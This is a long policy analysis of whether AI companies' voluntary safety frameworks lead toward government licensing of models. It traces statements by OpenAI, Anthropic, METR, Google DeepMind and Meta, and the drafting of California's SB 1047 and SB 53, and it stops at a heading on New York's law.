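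Some accounts exaggerated the change. GigaLaw's headline, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, applies "disastrous" to regulation in general, but the article applies it only to mandatory approval. Altman had plainly reversed his position on licensing, though. Saying that models were not yet powerful enough to need a license would have been consistent with his 2023 testimony, but he condemned the requirement itself.

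Political convenience is one likely reason Altman changed his position. Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, notes that senators mainly discussed how to restrain AI under President Biden, then turned to building it out under President Trump. Altman may also have changed his mind as he saw more of how governments handle AI. We can't tell from his public statements which reason mattered more.

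By September 2026, Altman spoke favorably of government review, as long as it was voluntary. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he confirmed that the administration had examined Astra before its release and said of the optional process, "But we of course did it." He expected close work with the American and British safety institutes to become more important as models improved. OpenAI had published its own policy blueprint that June, but in the interview he described voluntary cooperation, not a license.

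### What the dates rule out

Anthropic published the first scaling policy on September 19, 2023, 18 weeks after Altman's testimony. By then Microsoft had published its blueprint, the white paper had appeared, and Blumenthal and Hawley had announced their plan. The licensing proposals of 2023 therefore cannot have grown out of published scaling policies, which contradicts the simplest version of the stepping-stone account, in which voluntary frameworks come first.

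Influence could have run the other way. The safety standards in Anderljung and colleagues' paper read like an outline of a scaling policy. Developers would test for dangerous abilities and then follow rules matched to the result, from no extra restrictions for a harmless model to no release for one whose severe risks they could not control. Anthropic may have drawn on proposals like this one, or both may have drawn on work already under way. Altman's written testimony describes more than six months of testing on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, including an outside check of whether the model could act autonomously. In an expert survey cited in the white paper, 98% of the 51 respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading labs should assess risks before releasing a model.

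The dates don't rule out that frameworks helped licensing later, for example through the tests that companies developed under them. The companies' motives are also unclear from the dates, since Altman had recommended a licensing agency before OpenAI wrote its framework.

Later events give the escalation claim little support. Between 2023 and 2025 more companies adopted frameworks, while OpenAI and Microsoft stopped asking for licenses. Perhaps the frameworks eased the pressure for licensing, as Chilson and Thierer had hoped voluntary codes would. The change of government is at least as good an explanation, since it would have made licensing less attractive to the companies with or without frameworks.

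Critics of licensing saw a possible link between voluntary frameworks and licensing almost at once. Guha and colleagues examined Anthropic's policy soon after it appeared and singled out its suggestion that a company should test a model before release and, at higher levels of danger, let outside auditors verify the results. They wrote that this "could easily translate into a licensing regime with auditing requirements". To create such a regime, a legislature would still need to add an official with the power to refuse approval.

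## Did the authors of safety frameworks want them to become law?

Some of them did, and said so at the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, made its case for scaling policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy. METR hoped that voluntary policies would "provide a testbed" for binding rules, and it had a rough sequence in mind. More than one developer would adopt a policy within months. Outsiders would compare and criticize the policies while the companies learned what worked. Governments could eventually draw on the tested methods and hire the people who had run them.

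METR wanted rules that went well beyond requiring developers to publish documents. Developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities, and a model would face restrictions when nothing else could contain the risk. METR's list of possible tools included industry standards, outside audits, national regulation, treaties and sanctions. It did not think regulators should just copy a company's policy, since outsiders would probably demand higher standards than the company had set for itself. METR did not specify who would decide that a model needed restricting. If an agency had to decide before each release, that would be a license, but a court could also decide after release.

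METR added its plainest statement on the subject when it revised the page on October 26, 2023, writing that it did not intend scaling policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future." The passage about a testbed was there from the start. Some readers had worried that METR would appear to endorse voluntary policies in place of regulation. So the early pressure on METR came from people who feared that frameworks would delay or prevent binding rules, whereas libertarian critics fear that frameworks will lead to them.

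METR credits much of the design of scaling policies to Paul Christiano. That October, he said voluntary promises would fall short because some companies would never make them, oversight of the others would be weak, and the public should demand more safety than developers would choose to provide. But he expected the policies to make good regulation more likely by showing lawmakers what developers could already do, getting people used to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary, and giving companies practice in procedures that a law might require. He said he would have had serious doubts about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

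Christiano's post is clear evidence for critics that one of the designers saw frameworks as a step toward law. It is less clear what kind of law he had in mind. He suggested that governments might require developers to add protective measures before training any model larger than those that existed at the time. This would be a conduct duty if developers judged for themselves whether their measures were good enough, and a license if an official had to agree first. He didn't specify which. He also said that he was no expert on policy, and that he had mostly promoted scaling policies where the likely alternative was less action. His post is only weak evidence that frameworks would have the effect he predicted.

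### Anthropic's "prototype"

Unlike METR and Christiano, Anthropic spoke as a company that would have to obey the rules. A year after them, in October 2024, it wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it", and urged governments to act within 18 months.

Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publish their scaling policies and, for each new generation of models, their risk evaluations, with some way to verify what they published. It also wanted governments to push companies toward better policies, and suggested several ways to do this without choosing among them. Regulators could name the dangers a policy must address and leave the details to the company, or set standards for the policy itself. They could also compare companies' policies and hold accountable any company that fell obviously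 short of best practice.

These ideas range from requiring companies to be transparent to something like regulating their conduct. None gives anyone the power to approve a model. A regulator that sets standards for scaling policies could reject a company's policy, but a company with an acceptable policy would still decide which models to release. Anthropic preferred a federal law, which could override state law, and saw the states as a backstop. On paper, then, Anthropic wanted its framework to be a template for legislation, and the legislation it described did not require licenses.

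In February 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped its policy would encourage other companies to write similar ones, which might become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". It had also hoped that when a model crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds, Anthropic would voluntarily add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to do the same. This would have been a way to escalate, because each dangerous new ability would have come with a company's test results and a request for action.

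Anthropic says the alarms mostly failed and left it with a weak case to put to governments, because its models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

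Anthropic wrote this account after California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring frameworks, so it had a reason to present those laws as part of the plan. But Anthropic had described the same hope in a 2024 post, before any of the three requirements was in force, which makes the account more credible.

In the February post, Anthropic also promised to propose a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that become stricter as the risk increases. This was one of the first goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that its revised scaling policy requires it to publish. In July, Anthropic recorded in the roadmap that it had met the goal with a proposal published in June, in which it asked for government authority to block models. This is the most direct link between a company's voluntary framework and a request for binding control. The goal was not a hard commitment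 and placed no duty on any government, but by 2026 campaigning for stricter law was part of how Anthropic carried out its framework.

### Why Anthropic asked for more

The proposal came out on June 10, 2026, two days before the government's export order against Anthropic's models. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Anthropic wrote in a summary with the same title that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and it wanted the government to have more authority than current law or any bill then before Congress would provide. Axios likewise judged, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

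Amodei gave two reasons why Anthropic had previously asked for less. One was that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own scaling policy. He wrote that if the company fixed a rigid list of requirements in advance, those that turned out to matter little were likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own policy.

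Amodei's other reason was politics. He said measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This supports the critics, because if politics held Anthropic back, the company wanted more than it was asking for. If it was held back by ignorance instead, its 2024 post described what it really wanted at the time. Amodei did not say which reason weighed more.

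He openly described transparency laws as preparation. They would "tee up a fast reaction in the future", and the evidence they produced would help legislators write stricter rules "when and if" the risks became clearer. Anthropic says the risks did become clearer in 2026, when its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. So Anthropic did intend transparency laws to lead to stricter ones if the danger materialized. It was open about this rather than secretly planning a harsh law while asking for a mild one, but because it strongly expected the danger, it also expected to reach the stricter law.

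### A license or a power to block?

In a separate document, the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the usual 10^26, so a cluster that needs 96 days to reach the usual threshold would reach this one in less than ten. The financial test exempts smaller companies, but it would also exempt a laboratory with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget, however dangerous its models were. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

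The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and certify each year that it had done so. It would also have to publish a risk report every six months, release a system card describing the model's abilities and test results with each major release, and report serious incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator engaged by the developer would read the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review.

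The agency would use all this material to look for any of four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required documents and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in spite of their safeguards.

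If the agency found a violation, it could seek fines or a ban on the developer's further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could seek limits on models already in use.

This power to block releases differs from licensing because nothing in the document requires a developer to wait for permission. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which comes out twice a year, and does not have to clear each model before release. If the agency does nothing, the developer can release the model. Anthropic mentions licensing only for evaluators. Its request for authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases also leaves room for a weaker power, since a legislature could deter them with fines alone.

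Anthropic suggests several safeguards against misuse of the power. The agency might have to sue for every remedy, though it could get a temporary order in an emergency. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court process. If an evaluator found that a released model gives real help to people making biological weapons, the agency would have to file a lawsuit under the first safeguard, and the model would stay available until a judge ruled or the agency obtained an emergency order.

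Parts of the proposal come closer to licensing. A developer banned from further releases would have to correct its violations before launching anything new, which would be much like needing a license. Ideally, Anthropic would also like a government agency to be able to carry out the evaluations. If the enforcing agency did this, the rule against acting on its own view of the risk would constrain it very little, because its own evaluation could establish the fourth violation.

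Amodei's essay is less precise than the proposal. He compares AI models to airplanes and wants their release "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Airliners need government approval before they carry passengers, so a legislator who took the comparison literally would require a license for AI models. The more detailed proposal is the better guide to what Anthropic proposed, but critics who read only the essay had some reason to think it called for licensing.

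Out of Control was therefore wrong to say that Anthropic had called for FDA-style licensing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also overstates the proposal. It says Amodei wants an agency that can block releases "from Day 1", but Anthropic says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Still, a legislature could turn the proposal into a license by adding only that no covered model may go on sale until the evaluator has reported and the agency has agreed.

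### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Anthropic. It would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would conduct the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

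That last provision reverses the way a license works, because delay by the agency would amount to consent. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) read the blueprint closely and concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with their releases. OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warned that if Congress did so before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would be gone with nothing yet in their place.

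OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed part of a licensing system. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit to a government test before release, but nobody could stop the release. Anthropic's would let the government block a model, but developers would not have to wait for a decision before releasing it. Congress could combine the mandatory test with the blocking power and create a licensing system neither company asked for. This could happen whatever the companies intended, and it is a more plausible route from their proposals to licensing than a hidden plan.

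OpenAI's position kept changing. That summer it delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Gizmodo reported. In July its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the states for converging on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he also warned against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews that federal experts could handle better.

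By September, after Astra, Lehane (2026) was more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including some the company had not endorsed before. He did not say who would make a developer stop if it failed to meet the standards. If it would be a government agency, OpenAI has moved some way from its June proposal for an evaluator without a veto, and back toward the position Altman took in 2023 and rejected in 2025.

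### Google DeepMind and Meta at opposite ends

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the proposal closest to licensing. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan, published on July 14, for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organization that oversees Wall Street under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so that the body could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country.

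That final stage is in effect a license, even though a private body would run it. Hassabis described the sequence that critics warn about, in which a voluntary stage leads to mandatory approval. But the voluntary stage in his plan is a shared testing program that does not depend on companies' own safety frameworks. He published the plan in a personal essay, so it is better evidence of what the laboratory's head wants than of what Google would lobby for.

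Anthropic's Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent", according to Axios, and Fortune (2026) reports that Altman called it "thoughtful". Fortune adds that David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saw merit in the idea and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Yet Hassabis's plan, unlike Anthropic's, would eventually require approval before release. Sacks seems to care more about who approves models than about whether they need approval.

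Meta has had a safety framework since 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants much less control. In an August manifesto, he argued that the greatest risk from AI is one government or entity having too much power over it, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he did propose that developers share partly trained models with the government so its engineers could find and fix security flaws before the models were finished. This would give officials early access to the models but no say over their release.

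Meta's spending supports the same conclusion. Platformer reports that the company has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intends to spend substantial money supporting its legislative proposals. A company's spending is usually better evidence of what it wants than its manifestos, and these two companies, which both have safety frameworks, are committing money to opposite goals.

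### Whose intent, and when?

Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, according to GovAI. It makes little sense to ask what "the labs" intended as a group, because Meta's and Google DeepMind's positions differ so much. Claims about intent need to specify who wanted something and when. It is fair to say that METR wanted binding restrictions in 2023, or that Anthropic wanted a power to block in June 2026. The best evidence of Anthropic's earlier aims is its 2024 post, which suggests that it wanted legislation but not that it wanted licensing.

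Having a framework is also weak evidence that a company wants licensing. Altman came out against licensing after OpenAI had adopted its framework, and Meta has a framework but fights binding rules. When several companies moved toward binding control in the summer of 2026, they cited their models' capabilities, especially in cybersecurity. A company without a framework could have drawn the same conclusion from the same models.

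Anthropic's case is harder to dismiss because its framework now includes goals for changing the law, and those goals are getting more ambitious. Amodei wrote in June that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and that governments might then need stronger measures than the ones he was proposing. In October, Anthropic added to its roadmap a plan to publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to publish them. Its June proposal dealt mainly with the release of finished models. Rules on the pace of development could also cover training runs and, depending on how Anthropic writes them, could include the permission requirement that it has so far left out.

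## Did California's SB 1047 turn safety protocols into a license?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety protocol, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, less than five months after Anthropic published the first scaling policy. The legislature passed a weaker version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. None of the main versions made developers wait for a state official's approval, but a draft from June would have let private auditors refuse approval.

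### The bill as introduced

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could perform as well. It set no minimum training cost, so a small company that trained an equally capable model cheaply would also have had to comply.

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to send a certificate explaining its basis, under penalty of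 perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The developer was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol" specifying which test results would show that the model was safe enough. It also had to hold off on training or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A court could fine violators up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations, even if nobody was harmed.

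The Division could not approve or refuse a model. It would review developers' yearly certifications, publish summaries, charge fees and advise the attorney general, who could sue. But it could write standards, and a developer working under a protocol had to "implement all covered guidance".

"Covered guidance" also included industry best practices, such as the tests and precautions that developers of comparable models already used. If Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a costly new test that came to count as best practice, competitors might have had to adopt it too, without another legislative vote. This supports the claim that voluntary practices can become law, although the result would have been a rule about how developers must act rather than a license.

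### The auditor's certificate

The bill came closest to licensing in a draft described in *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing. The committee proposed that, from 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Frontier Model Division would decide which auditors could issue certificates.

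The committee nevertheless wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". This was true only in that no official would have ruled on individual models. The auditor's certificate would have amounted to a license issued by a private firm. Releasing a model without one would have been unlawful, and the auditor would have had to look beyond the paperwork, because the bill prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

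Chilson and Thierer had warned in 2023 that audit rules would create veto points, and the committee created one with very little redrafting. The bill already required the Division to accredit auditors, whom developers could choose to hire. The committee made the audit compulsory and required it before release.

Lawmakers soon removed the veto. By August, the bill required only a yearly compliance audit, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

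The committee also removed the exemption for developers that certified a model before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this a "catch-22" because a developer would have to train a model to test it, but could not train it before certifying it. The chamber exaggerated, since a developer that could not certify its model could train it under a protocol instead. But the committee agreed that asking for a judgment on a model that did not yet exist was confusing.

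### The version that passed

Lawmakers made the last big changes in mid-August. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and restricted the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred, according to Tech Policy Press. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

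The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the operation thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from inflation adjustments.

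The dollar amounts would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at a rental price of $1.44 an hour. Below that price, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill. Officials would have needed a new law to extend the rules to small developers' cheaper training runs, as Howard feared a licensing board would do.

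Before training, a developer had to secure the model, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, publish its safety protocol with sensitive parts removed, and send a copy to the attorney general. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Within 30 days of release, it had to file a statement of compliance. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year, but it never had to wait for the state to reply before training or releasing a model.

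The safety standard also changed. Earlier drafts required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model or that its safeguards would be enough. The final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the results. A careful developer would therefore have had a defense even if its model caused a disaster.

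A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. But these fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer simply failed to publish its protocol, the attorney general's main remedy would have been a court order.

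The final text made injunctions easier to get in one respect, by dropping the February text's requirement of harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could have asked a judge to stop the release of an unreasonably dangerous model before it hurt anyone.

On the eight-step scale from a voluntary promise to a license, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Steps included | Who could keep a model off the market |
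|---|---|---|
| February 2024, as introduced | Reporting to the state (2), incident reports (3), registration (4), a conduct duty (6) and a power to block, held by the courts (7) | The developer, or a judge if the attorney general sued |
| June 2024, with the committee's amendments | All of these, plus a compulsory audit (5) that would have worked like a license (8) from 2028 | The developer, an accredited private auditor, or a judge |
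| August 2024, as passed | Steps 2 to 6, and a power to block, held by the courts (7) | The developer, or a judge if the attorney general sued |

### What the bill took from company policies

Wiener said the bill would codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise compared the required risk assessments to "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Several duties in the final bill resemble the scaling policy Anthropic published in 2023.

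| Duty in the final bill | Anthropic's 2023 policy | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model could cause a critical harm | Test for dangerous abilities before release | A legal definition of the harms, and records that would let outsiders repeat the tests |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Pause if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | A judge could overrule the company on what was unreasonable |
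| Write a protocol, follow it and explain how it can change | A policy that the company wrote and could revise | Enforcement in court, and publication of major changes within 30 days |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Let outsiders verify test results at higher levels of danger | Audits for every covered developer, with a published report |

Other duties went beyond what a company could promise on its own. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and keep records for the attorney general. A licensing agency would need much the same information to catch unlicensed developers.

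The resemblance is good evidence that lawmakers wanted to make existing practice compulsory, but weaker evidence that they worked from a scaling policy. The "commitments" could equally have been promises companies had made to governments. According to the encyclopedia entry, Wiener introduced an outline of the legislation, SB 294, in September 2023. Anthropic published its policy that same month, so the idea for the bill probably came from somewhere else.

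Company policies would have had a clearer influence after the bill became law. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was compared with those of companies with similar models. One company's stricter framework could therefore have raised the legal standard for the others. This was softer than the February rule on best practices, because the comparison would not have been decisive.

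### The case that it was licensing

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 2, two weeks before the last major amendments. *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), as the letter is titled, never describes the bill as licensing. The firm came closest when it complained that developers would have to certify their models' risks to the government "even before those products are made commercially available". But developers would not have had to wait for the government to respond, and in the final version the first statement was due after release.

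The firm was right about some of the wording. Wiener wrote to it on July 1 that the shutdown rule applied only to models under the developer's control. The firm replied that the text set this limit for modified copies but not for the original model. The committee's June draft had the same gap, and the August amendments closed it.

The firm conceded that perjury requires a willful falsehood, but worried that executives would have to swear to very uncertain judgments about risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* describes other critics' much stronger claims that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes.

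The industry group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, written about an earlier draft, that the bill was an unconstitutional "prior restraint" on code, which the group considers a form of speech. A prior restraint stops speech before publication, as a licensing system for newspapers would. The argument fits the June draft, which would have let an auditor hold up every covered model. It is much weaker against the final bill, which would have let a developer release its model unless a judge ordered otherwise.

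The group also quoted Jon Askonas, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said open-source developers would have to "cast themselves on the mercy of regulators" to learn which harms counted as unreasonable. That was a fair worry while the Division could write binding standards. The final bill left the question to the courts and required developers only to consider the state's guidance.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest reply to the critics after the August amendments. "At heart, the bill is a transparency bill," he wrote in *Guide to SB 1047*. He argued that developers already have a general legal duty to take reasonable care, so the main change would be that the public could read their safety plans and test results. He conceded that the attorney general could also seek an order against a dangerous release, though he thought a court would rarely grant one.

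Mowshowitz's description of SB 1047 is more accurate than the comparison with licensing, but it understates the bill's reach. The bill would have banned developers from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, even if they described it honestly, and would have let a state official enforce that ban.

Mowshowitz had a better answer to the complaint that "reasonable care" was too vague. He argued that a developer that wants to know in advance that it has met the standard is asking for a government evaluation before release. A license would give developers more certainty, but only by letting an official decide. Critics who objected to both the vague standard and state control over releases wanted certainty without government approval, and the two are hard to combine.

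Some objections applied only to the early drafts. By the end of August, the bill no longer required developers to certify a model before training it, exposed executives to perjury charges, or created the Division. The new $10 million minimum also resolved Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the rules on fine-tuning had no cost threshold. The firm's claim that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training was doubtful under any draft, because its evidence was that many startups had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on computing power for one model.

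The amendments did not fix the problem for open models. The original developer remained responsible for copies that other people had cheaply modified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that extra training on about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) can start to change a model's behavior, while GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion. Almost anyone can afford the smaller amount. A developer could not lawfully publish a model if it had no reasonable way to keep the model safe once people could download and retrain it. For that developer, the bill would have been a ban, with no license to apply for. Mowshowitz accepted this and thought such a model should not be published.

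### What the AI companies asked for

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they and several industry associations argued that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as the spread of biological weapons. That position is compatible with Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal license, but OpenAI was still opposing a state bill that would have required a protocol much like the framework it already had.

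Anthropic sent lawmakers a "Support if Amended" letter. Mowshowitz reports that the company asked them to drop the Frontier Model Division and that many of the August changes followed its suggestions. A company that wanted California to license models would have had good reason to keep the division, which could write standards and might later have gained more power. Anthropic may have preferred a federal agency, but its letter is still evidence against the claim that it was working toward licensing in 2024.

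### Newsom's veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions licensing or a need for permission. Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security." He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

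Newsom also wanted rules better grounded in evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He may have had other reasons too. The Los Angeles Times highlighted the industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and a governor has little reason to cite lobbying in a veto message.

Nothing in Governor Newsom's veto message suggests that he was protecting developers from mandatory safety rules. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. His complaint about small but dangerous models was, if anything, an argument for regulating more developers than SB 1047 would have covered. A year later, after a working group studied the question, he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

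## How far do the California, New York and Illinois laws go beyond transparency?

All three state laws go beyond transparency by making it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own safety framework, even if it does so openly. New York and Illinois also make large developers register with the state, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit. None of the three gives an official or an auditor the power to block a release.

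California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties in SB 315 begin a year later.

### SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom turned to an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, published in June 2025, favored a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose enough about their safety practices for outsiders to check them. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, adopts key elements of that report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

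The findings at the start of SB 53 are strong evidence that lawmakers used voluntary frameworks as a template. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice". But some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, it wrote, so the state needed to make reporting mandatory and standardized. It is less clear where SB 1047's drafters got their ideas. The companies did not sponsor SB 53, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's source as three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

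SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, and how the developer reviews those safeguards before a release. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents to which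 a model contributes in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

In California, a large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish the report when it releases the model, so officials get no waiting period to read it first. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

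Some of SB 53's duties also apply to smaller frontier developers. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law without facing one of those fines.

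California's SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the attorney general can sue. Violations include failing to make required disclosures, making misleading statements, and failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The law therefore partly regulates how developers act, as well as what they disclose.

The law goes only partly beyond transparency because the legislature specified which topics a framework must cover but let companies decide what to say about them. For example, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" outside testing, but the developer may apparently write that it does very little.

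A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could perhaps weaken a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and announce the change weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old version bound the company until the new one was published, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

The fines give companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with strict, specific commitments has more ways to break the law than one with vague commitments. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, and there may be no connection, but any company's lawyers would now check a draft framework for commitments the company might violate.

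### New York gave up its ban on dangerous releases

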